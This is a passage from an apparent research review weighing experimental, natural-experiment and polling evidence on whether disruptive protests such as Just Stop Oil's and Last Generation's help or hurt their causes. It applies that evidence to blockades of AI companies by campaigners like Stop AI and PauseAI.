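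Nylund's team also compared protests that targeted a fossil fuel company's employees with protests that targeted shoppers. Nylund thinks participants may have seen both groups as fairly ordinary people, neither especially to blame. The comparison gives blockaders outside an AI company no reason to expect the public to regard its engineers as fair targets.

### Whether radicals help moderates

A group that loses support might still help other groups in its movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each person read about one group, rated it, and then read about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda separately so they could distinguish the effects of each.

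In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and company entrances and threw animals' blood and entrails over delivery trucks. Some of its members also advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

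| Average rating (the experiments used different scales) | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification with the moderate group | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

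Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them and increased support for the moderate group. The explanation that best fits the data is that the moderates looked more reasonable next to people throwing entrails, so participants identified with them more and supported them more. Feinberg and Willer worked on both papers, and the findings are compatible because they concern different organisations. A blockade could, for example, reduce support for Stop AI while improving the public's view of PauseAI.

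The benefit to the moderate group was small, though, at about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If you picked one person from each condition at random, the one who had read about radical tactics would be the stronger supporter of the moderate group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

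A radical agenda was even worse for the group that held it. In the same experiment, it cut the group's support from 4.46 to 2.53 without significantly increasing support for the moderates. Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' goal was modest, but by only 0.05 when it was extreme. The climate experiment had a similar but weaker pattern, with gains of 5.1 and 2.6 points. These differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, they matter for Stop AI, whose tactics and demands are both more radical than PauseAI's.

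The experiments are also limited as evidence about blockades. Neither tested a purely nonviolent blockade, since stone-throwing is violence. Participants always read about two groups, so the results don't show whether a moderate group is better off with a radical neighbour than with none. Simpson and colleagues admit that describing the groups one after the other may make readers more likely to contrast them. With more time in between, readers might have forgotten the details and judged the whole movement by its worst members. An opponent could encourage this by claiming that the two groups were the same.

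Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policy or people's willingness to eat less meat. This is harder to reconcile with Feinberg and colleagues' finding that support for the cause itself usually fell. Perhaps support held up in Simpson and colleagues' experiments because participants also read about a moderate group. If so, radical tactics would be riskier for a movement with no well-known moderates.

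A replication by another team was only partly successful. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people in Britain a fake newspaper article about protests against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 people in the United States one about protests against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American one, it reduced support for the radicals but did not increase support for the moderates.

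Evidence from the press suggests that any benefit may be brief and depend on politics. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation rose over a 30-day period, articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future than its own coverage predicted. Comments at left-leaning outlets also became more favourable, but those at right-leaning outlets became less so. The benefit did not appear over longer periods. The study was not an experiment, but its results are a reason for caution when a campaign needs support from both parties.

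### Persuading opponents and politicians

Disruption might still work on people who resist change, if it makes doing nothing uncomfortable. In *Disrupting the system constructively*, Shuman, Saguy and colleagues (2021) studied what they call nonnormative nonviolent action, which breaks accepted rules without violence. Across four settings with 3,650 participants in total, they compared how this, conventional protest and violence affected an advantaged group's support for concessions to a disadvantaged one. Nonviolent rule-breaking was particularly effective among the members most resistant to change.

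They attribute this to "constructive disruption". The disruption makes the problem hard to ignore, and the lack of violence shows that the protesters want a solution. One of their studies tested this explanation directly, another measured reactions to a real protest, and a third followed people for two months during an ongoing movement. In their discussion, part of which Ethical Psychology reproduces, they caution against simply concluding that such tactics are the "most effective".

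Part of the reason for the conflict with Feinberg and colleagues is that the two teams asked different questions. A person can dislike protesters, feel no connection with them, and still favour a concession that would end the trouble. This would be good news for campaigners who want a law and don't mind being unpopular.

But AI campaigners say that everyone is in danger, including the engineers they obstruct, so they don't fit the theory's original case of a disadvantaged group asking an advantaged one for fairer treatment. Climate and animal campaigns are more like theirs, and researchers have had to extend the theory to cover such issue-based movements, as in *Revisiting constructive disruption*. *Evidence for the effectiveness of large scale disruptive protests* (2026) adds newer support. It concludes that nonviolent disruption helped Israel's pro-democracy movement win support from opponents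 while still mobilising its own side, though that movement was far bigger than anything AI campaigners have organised.

A protest's size also seems to matter to politicians. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed television news items about a demonstration to elected politicians in Belgium, varying how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. The politicians responded most to numbers and unity. This is a disadvantage for a blockade by half a dozen people, whose main strength is commitment. But the study tested a demonstration, and a blockade might affect politicians differently.

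### Experiments about AI

No published experiment appears to have varied the tactics of a protest about AI. Researchers have instead tested what campaigners say. In its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments in Britain and the United States. Each experiment would have eight conditions, covering different harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. Researchers would then measure whether people intended to act and whether they did so, for example by signing a petition.

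*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a larger British trial that the group ran later, in March 2026, with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now.

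If a blockade over extinction recruits fewer people than a lawful protest about a data centre, the reason may be the message rather than the tactic. The same account cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This suggests that talk of extinction can raise concern, even if it rarely gets people to act.

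Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI makes it harder to mobilise people. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. A blockade that looked like one party's protest might also make people harder to mobilise, but they did not test one.

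Someone could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. Participants would read about a lawful march, a blockade or no protest, with the protesters demanding either a pause or a permanent ban. The researchers would ask participants for their views on the protesters, a pause and a moderate AI safety group. The experiment would need roughly 800 people per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a benefit to moderates as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

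### From a vignette to a real blockade

Even that experiment would measure reactions to a single reading, usually within minutes. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that negative results have come largely from laboratory experiments with fictional groups, while research on real groups or in natural settings has more often found neutral or positive effects. They suggest that people may feel annoyed or threatened when they first encounter a group, and that these feelings could fade as they get used to it. Polls taken around real campaigns, such as Just Stop Oil's, can track opinion for longer, but they lack random assignment. Most people have never heard of Stop AI, so for now their first reaction to it may be fairly close to what laboratory experiments find.

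A vignette also leaves out the experience of being obstructed. Reading about a road closure is much less annoying than missing a hospital appointment because of one, so an experiment may understate the anger of people at the scene. But those people are a tiny share of the public, and most voters will only read about the blockade.

What those voters read will depend on journalists and opponents. In an experiment, researchers write a balanced paragraph and make sure everyone sees it. A newspaper may ignore a march, or put a blockade on the front page and leave out what the protesters wanted. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that right-leaning German outlets have tended to portray climate activists as criminals, while left-leaning ones have given more space to their demands. An AI company would also give its side of the story, and a court case might bring the blockade back into the news months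 later. Supporters of disruption count on this publicity, but the usual experiment cannot include it.

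## Natural experiments on protests, votes and opinion

Experiments with invented news reports can't show whether a protest changes how people vote months later. Comparing places that had a protest with places that didn't is misleading, because people protest most where many of their neighbours already agree with them. A county with a big rally against taxes, for example, probably had many conservative voters beforehand. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a chance event, most often rain, makes some protests larger than others.

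### The rainfall method

When a movement holds rallies across the country on the same day, some people stay at home where it rains. Rain on one day has nothing to do with local politics, so wet and dry places should otherwise be alike on average. If they later vote differently, rally attendance is the likely reason.

Some places are rainier than others, though, and may vote differently for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore use decades of weather records to compare places that were about equally likely to have rain on that date, only some of which got it.

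To estimate what each extra protester achieved, researchers must also assume that rain affected later votes only by reducing attendance. But rain might make a rally less enjoyable for those who come or discourage reporters from covering it. The comparison would then still show that the rallies mattered, but it would overstate the effect of each extra protester.

Another difficulty is that neighbouring counties often have similar voters, and a single storm can soak dozens of them. If those counties all drifted towards one party for some other reason, treating them as independent would mean counting one coincidence as dozens of pieces of evidence. Researchers often allow for this by treating the counties within a state as related when they calculate the margin of error.

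Researchers can check whether that correction worked by repeating the analysis with rainfall from placebo dates, which are days with no protest. Rain in April 1994 can't have kept anyone away from a rally in 2009, so it should not predict votes in 2010. If many placebo dates seem to have effects as large as the protest day's, the original result may be a coincidence.

### The Tea Party rallies

The Tea Party was a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's taxes and spending. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in more than 500 counties. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. Rain roughly halved attendance but had no significant relationship with how the counties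 had voted in 2008, which suggests that the wet and dry counties were politically similar before the rallies.

In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the proportion of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in dry counties than in rainy ones, and the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 points higher. The number of Democratic votes barely changed, so the rallies seem mainly to have brought out Republicans who would otherwise have stayed at home. Opinions also shifted. In a survey just before the election, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 points higher in dry districts, and the average across all districts was 12%.

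Rain reduced attendance by 0.082% of the population and Republican votes by 1.04% of the population, which works out to about 12 or 13 fewer Republican votes for each missing protester. By 2010, dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers, and their rallies that year were roughly twice as large as those in wet counties. Madestam and colleagues think that people who met at the first rallies went on to recruit others, so the original protesters did not necessarily persuade a dozen people each. They argue that if the rallies had only informed politicians about public opinion, the effect should have faded as other information arrived, and it did not.

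The rallies also affected Congress. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than those from wet districts, out of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire. Few studies trace a protest's effects as far as legislators, though many of the bills would have passed or failed anyway.

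The effect on the Republican vote share was significant at the 5% level by the usual calculation, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than one time in 20. But the team then tested 627 placebo dates, and 9.1% of them produced an effect at least as large in either direction, so the usual calculation somewhat overstated the result's significance. The evidence is stronger when all the outcomes are averaged, since only 2.9% of placebo dates produced an average effect as large as the protest day's.

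### Earth Day, the Women's March and Black Lives Matter

Other researchers have used weather to study three more American protests. Michael Dickens reviewed their work in 2025 and found that its quality varied.

Hungerman and Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, when people across the United States demonstrated for environmental protection. Where it rained that day, people were less favourable to environmental causes in surveys taken between 1977 and 1993. Dickens rescaled these results to compare them with the Tea Party results. On that scale, dry weather raised favourable attitudes by 0.90 percentage points overall, though this could be chance. The increase among people under 20 was 1.67 points, which is probably a real effect. Hungerman and Moorthy also found fewer birth defects in the 1980s in places where Earth Day had been dry. They argue that the demonstrations led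 to stronger environmental protection, which reduced the pollution that can cause birth defects.

A link between one day's weather and the health of babies born a decade later is surprising, but the study did very well on its placebo tests, in which rain on other days did not predict birth defects in the same way. The pollution data are weaker. Of five pollutants, only carbon monoxide fell by a statistically significant amount, and two rose slightly. If cleaner surroundings explain the healthier births, we would expect a clearer drop in pollution.

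Larreboure and González studied the Women's March of January 2017. Rain did not predict attendance, so they used a statistical procedure to select the combination of weather conditions that did. They estimated that if an additional 1% of a county's population marched, turnout rose and candidates who were women or from other underrepresented groups gained about 12.7 percentage points in the 2018 elections. The result may be right, but researchers who can choose among many measures of the weather are more likely to find one that predicts attendance by chance. Dickens also noticed that their text and their table gave slightly different figures for the same estimate.

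Klein Teeselink and Melios studied the Black Lives Matter protests that began in late May 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd. They estimated that dry weather during the protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 2.7 points, and that each additional 1% of the population protesting raised it by 3.3 points. But the study failed its placebo tests. Rain in six of nine periods without the protests was also statistically significantly related to the vote, when chance alone should produce fewer than one such result. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, a month before the protests, had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during them.

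Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that wet weather tends to persist, so rain in April partly predicts rain in June. Dickens thought this possible but was not convinced, and left the study out of his main calculations. Leaving it out seems right, because we can't tell how much of the apparent effect came from the protests.

### What the reviewers concluded

Dickens was checking a 2022 literature review by James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, which rated how well research supported nine claims about protest movements.

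| Claim about protest movements | Social Change Lab's confidence |
|---|---|
| They can have significant short-term impacts | Strong |
| They can achieve intended outcomes in North America and Western Europe | Strong |
| They can shift voting by 2–5% | Medium |
| They can shift public opinion by up to 10% | Medium |
| They can influence public discussion and the media | Medium |
| They can influence policy | Low (mixed evidence) |
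| They can influence what policymakers believe | Low (little evidence) |
| They can achieve desired outcomes in the Global South | Low (little evidence) |
| They can have significant long-term impacts on opinion and discussion | Low (little evidence) |

Each claim is only that movements *can* have an effect. Özden and Glover deliberately studied unusually influential movements, mostly with at least 1,000 active participants, so their ratings don't measure how often an ordinary protest succeeds. The policy row matters most for anyone who wants a law to pause AI development, and its rating is low.

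The ratings also depended on how many sound studies supported a claim, and a "strong" rating required at least seven. A critic objected that this rule could make a useless method look good, because if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something with no effect, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance. Özden replied that the review had also looked for contrary studies, and that all five sound studies on voting found a positive effect in at least some settings. He calculated that chance would almost never produce five such results out of five, but his calculation assumes that researchers publish studies that find no effect as readily as those that find one.

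Dickens broadly accepted the ratings, though he thought "medium" would also be defensible for the two claims rated "strong". He found that the review had treated some correlations as causal. He went too far in writing that no natural experiment had tested any of the four low-rated claims, since the Tea Party study measured votes in Congress and the Earth Day study measured opinions up to 23 years later.

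He concluded that protests are 90% likely to work in certain contexts, but said it was unclear how far this applied elsewhere. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. He had little experience of combining studies statistically and did not fix his methods in advance, although he listed the changes he made. He did not rerun the original analyses, even where the researchers had published their data.

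His preferred measure was the change in vote share for each additional 1% of the population that protested. Only two studies provided a usable figure. The Tea Party estimate was 18.81 percentage points, and for the Women's March he used a cautious estimate of 9.62 points. He averaged the two, giving more weight to the more precise study, and got 11.95 points. The Women's March received about three quarters of the weight, so the average relies mostly on the study in which rain had failed to predict attendance.

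Very few people protest. Only about 0.16% of the population attended the Tea Party rallies, so an effect of 12 points for each 1% of the population protesting would amount to roughly 2 points.

Dickens then considered publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals publish positive results but not null results (findings of no effect). He had too few studies to detect it directly. In Orazani and colleagues' meta-analysis of protest experiments, published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones (0.39 standard deviations against 0.22), but the difference disappeared once the team controlled for the kinds of protest tested. So Dickens asked what would happen if, for every published study, there were an equally precise unpublished one that had found no effect.

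| What he pooled | Published studies only | With an equal number of null studies |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share per additional 1% of the population protesting | 11.95 points (p = 0.003) | 6.43 points (p = 0.11) |
| Vote share in dry places compared with wet ones | 1.59 points (p = 0.001) | 0.80 points (p = 0.049) |
| The same, without the Women's March | 1.14 points (p = 0.007) | 0.58 points (p = 0.104) |
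| Support for the protesters' aims | 2.68 points (p = 0.249) | 0.74 points (p = 0.256) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if protests had none. Dickens averaged the real results with the same number of zeros, so the effects on votes were bound to roughly halve. Most of them also stopped being statistically significant, which is more informative because it means that a few unpublished studies that found no effect could seriously weaken the case. Nobody knows whether any such studies exist. The effect on support for the protesters' aims was not significant even before he added the zeros.

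Dickens also used the variation in the results to estimate the risk of backfire, and found almost no risk. He warned readers not to take that estimate too seriously. Two or three successful national movements can't show how often protests in general backfire.

### Tactics and the press in the 1960s

Unlike these studies, Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compares one tactic with another, looking at black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He describes "agenda seeding" as the way activists with little power use tactics such as disruption to get their concerns into the news. The protesters' conduct strongly influences how the press then presents the protest. Reporters tend to write about rights if protesters stay nonviolent, even when the police attack them, and about disorder if protesters use violence, whatever the police do. Politicians and voters then react to the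 coverage.

Wasow tested each part of this account. Between December 1962 and mid-1963, a period of intense nonviolent protest, the share of Americans who told pollsters that civil rights was the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 48%. Nonviolent protests helped predict front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next day. Wasow also collected 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of 500 protests. "March" appeared about two and a half times as often in articles about nonviolent protests as in articles about violent ones, while "shot" was about three times as common in the articles about violent protests.

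He then compared how counties voted in presidential elections. Counties within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest in the two years before an election became 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more Democratic. Wasow treats the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for black Americans' interests, since the party was by then identified with civil rights. His method allows for permanent differences between counties, but as Dickens points out, activists may have protested more in counties that were already becoming more Democratic. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than a natural experiment.

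Wasow used rainfall as a natural experiment on violent protest. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out across the United States, and they were less likely where it rained. Wasow estimated that in counties that were at least 90% white, being near a violent protest reduced the Democratic share of the vote that November by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when few protests took place, was not significantly related to the vote.

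These two placebo periods are a much less thorough check than the 627 dates in the Tea Party study. The estimate is also several times larger than the 1.6 to 1.8 points that Wasow found when he compared similar counties without using rain. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Wasow cautiously assumed a loss of about 2 points when he simulated the 1968 presidential election without the violence, and Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

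When Dickens combined this result with the others, without separating violent from nonviolent protest, the average effect on votes fell to 1.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. He thought separating them was justified because a statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that both had the same effect.

But violence does not always turn voters against a cause. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that local support for spending on schools rose after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which followed the acquittal of police officers filmed beating Rodney King. According to Wasow, the riot mobilised some voters and moved opinion in a liberal direction on certain education measures.

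The two findings can both be true. Wasow measured how white voters across the country chose a president, while Enos and colleagues measured how people in and around one city voted on their own schools. Local people may have seen the riot as a sign of neglect, and distant voters may have seen only disorder on television. Wasow allows that violence may win some extra social spending, but argues that it also greatly increases the risk of lasting repressive laws. Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying lessons from the 1960s to later unrest, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots then were far more destructive.

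### From mass rallies to small blockades

The favourable natural experiments all concern large, nationwide and mostly lawful American protests about familiar issues. They are good evidence that a mass movement can gain by holding rallies, but they are much harder to apply to a dozen people blocking the entrance of an AI company.

The rainfall method needs hundreds of places where people planned to protest on the same day, so it can't measure the effect of a single small action. It also compares well-attended rallies with poorly attended ones, so it can show what a movement gains when more people come, but not what it would have gained by blocking a road instead. Özden acknowledged that almost no research examines small protests, although most protests are small. Dickens would expect small protests to work if large ones do, but he too found very little evidence.

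Even if the Tea Party estimate applied, a blockade by twelve protesters would bring in only about 150 votes, so it would have to work in some other way, most likely through publicity. The Tea Party rallies seem to have worked largely by bringing together people who then organised locally. A lawful rally is much better suited to that than a blockade, because newcomers can attend without risking arrest.

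Voters in the Tea Party study also had a clear way to act on their views, since one party opposed the taxes and spending that the protesters disliked. No American party is associated with the demand for a pause in AI development, so a voter persuaded by a protest may have no obvious candidate to support. Dickens adds that demands which attract crowds nationwide can't be far outside normal politics, and that more radical demands might be more likely to backfire. This concern applies more to Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban than to calls for stricter regulation.

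Evidence about violent protest can't replace the missing evidence about disruption. Wasow's main data on violent protest cover events with at least 30 participants and detectable injuries or property damage. Protesters who block a doorway and wait for the police cause neither, so the Democrats' losses in 1968 don't show that a blockade would backfire. The nonviolent protests he studied are a closer comparison because they included illegal sit-ins as well as lawful marches, but he did not separate the two, so we can't tell which did more good. He mentions research by Rojas (2006) on black-led protests at American universities, which found that more disruptive protests made sympathetic administrators less willing to support the movement's demands.

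The publicity a nonviolent protest gets also depends on how the police respond. Wasow describes how civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of the cameras. When police in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, left a picket line alone, one reporter called it "a dull story". A protest in San Francisco where police calmly remove a few people from an office doorway is also unlikely to get much publicity.

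## Polls before and after disruptive climate protests

Small groups of British climate protesters have blocked motorways and oil depots and interrupted sporting events. These actions are more like a blockade of an AI company than a national day of rallies is, because in both a few people try to cause a lot of disruption and attract publicity. Researchers have studied them by polling the public shortly before and after a campaign.

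Some of these polls question the same people twice, while others question a new sample each time. Questioning the same people is more precise, because a new sample might happen to contain more environmentalists than the first. But neither design includes a comparison group that missed the protests, since everyone in the country sees much the same news. Any change reflects everything that happened between the two polls, so researchers must work out how much of it the protesters caused.

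### Just Stop Oil on the M25

From 7 to 11 November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, which wanted Britain to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, climbed the gantries over the M25 motorway. There were often only one or two people on each, but they caused severe disruption. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov question a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November. Between 14 and 21 November, 1,415 of them answered again. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, and Social Change Lab's own earlier account gives these average scores:

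| What the survey measured | Before | After | Did it rise more among people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | Not applicable |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | Yes |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | Yes |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | No |

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the share who supported its goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* gives the larger increase, in support for the goals, as an increase in support for the organisation. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in reporting the larger increase.

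Support for Friends of the Earth grew more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which is the best evidence that the protesters contributed to the increase. This fits the laboratory finding that radicals can make moderates more popular. But any effect was small. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, and each extra point of awareness went with a rise of 0.09 points in support. If these figures use the same scales and the link is causal, greater awareness explains about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, or roughly a third.

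COP27, the United Nations climate summit, probably contributed to the rest, since it ran from 6 to 18 November and overlapped with the whole campaign. Someone who followed the summit closely might have noticed Just Stop Oil more and also warmed to Friends of the Earth, without either change causing the other. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then have been linked to support for climate policies too, and it wasn't. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because people can come to like an environmental group without changing their minds about policy.

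Support for climate policies rose, and Social Change Lab attributes most of the rise to COP27. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended, if anything, to become slightly less supportive of the policies, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The tendency seemed to come from those who had not initially identified with Friends of the Earth, while those who had tended to become more supportive. That would mean the protests polarised opinion, but the changes over the fortnight were only weak evidence of this.

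The measure of awareness is also flawed. After the protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60% also claimed to have heard of an organisation the researchers had made up. Comparing each person's answers before and after the protests removes some of this exaggeration, since people who exaggerate in one survey will probably do so in the other. The survey also described the radical and moderate groups one after the other, a weakness it shares with the laboratory experiments.

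Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil also did not make people more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. By contrast, Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", concluded that radical groups in the American civil rights movement had led white donors to give more to moderate ones. His study, described in Waging Nonviolence (2022), covered donations to seven major organisations between 1952 and 1970.

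### Blocking oil depots instead of drivers

Just Stop Oil's first campaign, in April 2022, obstructed the oil industry more directly by blocking refineries and depots. Extinction Rebellion held its own protests at the same time. Social Change Lab commissioned three separate surveys of about 2,000 people each, on 29 March, 9 April and 19 April. In the last survey, 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them.

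Support for Just Stop Oil's goals barely moved, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The questions did not mention the group, so they measured views of the policy, not the protesters. The margin of error allowed for only a very small fall, so this is fairly good evidence that people can dislike a disruptive protest without turning against its demands. It isn't evidence that the protests won anyone over. Just Stop Oil publicised the finding that 58% of adults backed its demand, but most of them must have backed it before the protests started.

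The proportion of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.09). The additional interest seemed to be in milder activities, as people were no more willing than before to commit civil disobedience.

Social Change Lab suspects that the public reacted more favourably to the April campaign than to the motorway protests because the April campaign targeted the industry instead of ordinary drivers. That would be encouraging for people who block the entrance of an AI company. But the two campaigns also differed in size, timing and competing news (Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the headlines in April), so comparing them can't show that the target made the difference.

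A reader of Social Change Lab's wider 2022 report on protest objected that people may give pollsters the answer that seems expected of them. Protests could make this more likely by making concern about the climate look more respectable, and polls would then show more concern even if people's beliefs hadn't changed.

### Attention without popularity

Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019 seem to have had a much bigger effect on salience. The share of British people who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17% before the protests to 29% immediately afterwards, according to polling that the Climate Emergency Fund cites. But school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary on climate change were also drawing attention to the subject around then. Chris Stark, who wrote a report urging Britain to cut its emissions to zero by 2050, credited both Extinction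 Rebellion and the documentary with changing minds, according to The Week's *Climate change could end human race, say majority of Brits*.

A YouGov analysis found that people disapproved of Extinction Rebellion's methods, but that 41% thought its warnings were about right or understated the problem, compared with 38% who thought they were overstated. The group's effect on emissions is much harder to determine. Social Change Lab estimated that Extinction Rebellion may have prevented between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions for each pound it spent, and called this its most uncertain finding.

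Insulate Britain, which blocked motorways in the autumn of 2021, is a better test of influence on policy because its demands were specific. It wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. According to The Week's *Insulate Britain*, 16% of the public viewed the group favourably and 53% unfavourably. The protests still raised the profile of home insulation. After the group gave up, the government introduced the Great British Insulation Scheme, which required energy suppliers to spend £1 billion on insulation between 2023 and 2026.

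The Climate Emergency Fund, which helped to fund the campaign, presents it as a success in *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation*. But the insulation scheme was far smaller than the protesters had demanded, and one critic told Big Issue that it was "all padding and no substance". The UK government had other reasons to act. High energy prices had made poorly insulated homes very expensive to heat, and its own assessment lists lower bills, less fuel poverty and better energy security among the scheme's aims.

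Commons Library reports a rough estimate of a 10% chance that Insulate Britain brought the policy forward by about a year, which is an average gain of about five weeks. On this estimate, Insulate Britain probably made no difference to the timing, though the average gain could still matter a lot if the policy is important enough.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won its demand. By then the Labour government had adopted a ban on new North Sea oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines three years of newspaper coverage and polls to see whether the campaign hurt its own cause.

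Just Stop Oil was extremely good at getting into the news. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march in London that drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but newspapers gave more attention to Just Stop Oil's disruptions that month. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a mass march and small-scale disruption.

The coverage rarely explained the demand, though. Only about 14% of articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences, and newspapers filed far more of the articles about the group under civil unrest and crime than under climate change. Reporters quoted activists in a large majority of a sample of articles from April 2022, but only about half as often in June 2023. Even in the left-leaning *Guardian*, the share of articles that clearly stated the group's demand fell from 19 of 27 in April 2022 to 2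 of 34 in June 2023. The right-leaning *Daily Mail* covered the group more than any other paper, and 31% of its print articles about the group contained a word such as "clowns", "fanatic" or "zealots".

When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people, or 7%, could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. The sample wasn't representative, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to sampling. A group blocking an AI company might also struggle to make its demand understood, especially if it wants a conditional pause.

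Attention to oil and gas licences did grow, from 106 British newspaper articles mentioning them in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. The increase followed a surge in articles about Just Stop Oil. But the Conservative government and the Labour opposition had meanwhile taken opposite sides on new licences, which would have produced many of those articles anyway.

In May 2023, more people supported the protesters' demand for a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July the opponents were ahead. Most of the change came from people who had voted Conservative in 2019. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new licences. By February 2025, opinion was roughly back to where it had been in May 2023.

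Berglund and colleagues blame the government's arguments rather than Just Stop Oil, particularly the argument about depending less on Russian energy, noting that hardly anyone knew what the group was asking for. This is plausible but may be too generous to the protesters. If they helped turn licences into a national issue and gave ministers an unpopular group to tie the ban to, they also contributed to the reaction. The damage was temporary and didn't prevent the ban. Nobody can say whether Labour would have adopted the ban without the campaign.

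General concern about climate change stayed high throughout, so the protests don't seem to have turned the public against climate action as a whole. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil was neither effective nor counterproductive in terms of public opinion. Davis and Finnerty disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

### Germany's Last Generation

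Germany has a similar contrast between a disruptive group and a moderate one. Last Generation (*Letzte Generation*) blocked roads without warning, while Fridays for Future mainly organised authorised demonstrations. Representative surveys show that Germans think worse of Last Generation than of Fridays for Future, but no published poll appears to have isolated the group's effect by questioning people before and after its blockades.

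Brehm and Gruhl (2024) used a German survey that followed the same people over time, and found that concern about the climate rose by about 1.2 percentage points in the fortnight after a climate protest. The Climate Emergency Fund notes that this was more than the rise of 0.5 to 0.8 points after a heatwave or dry spell, and that no section of the public became less concerned. However, the protests included lawful school strikes as well as civil disobedience, so the average is weak evidence of the effect of roadblocks alone.

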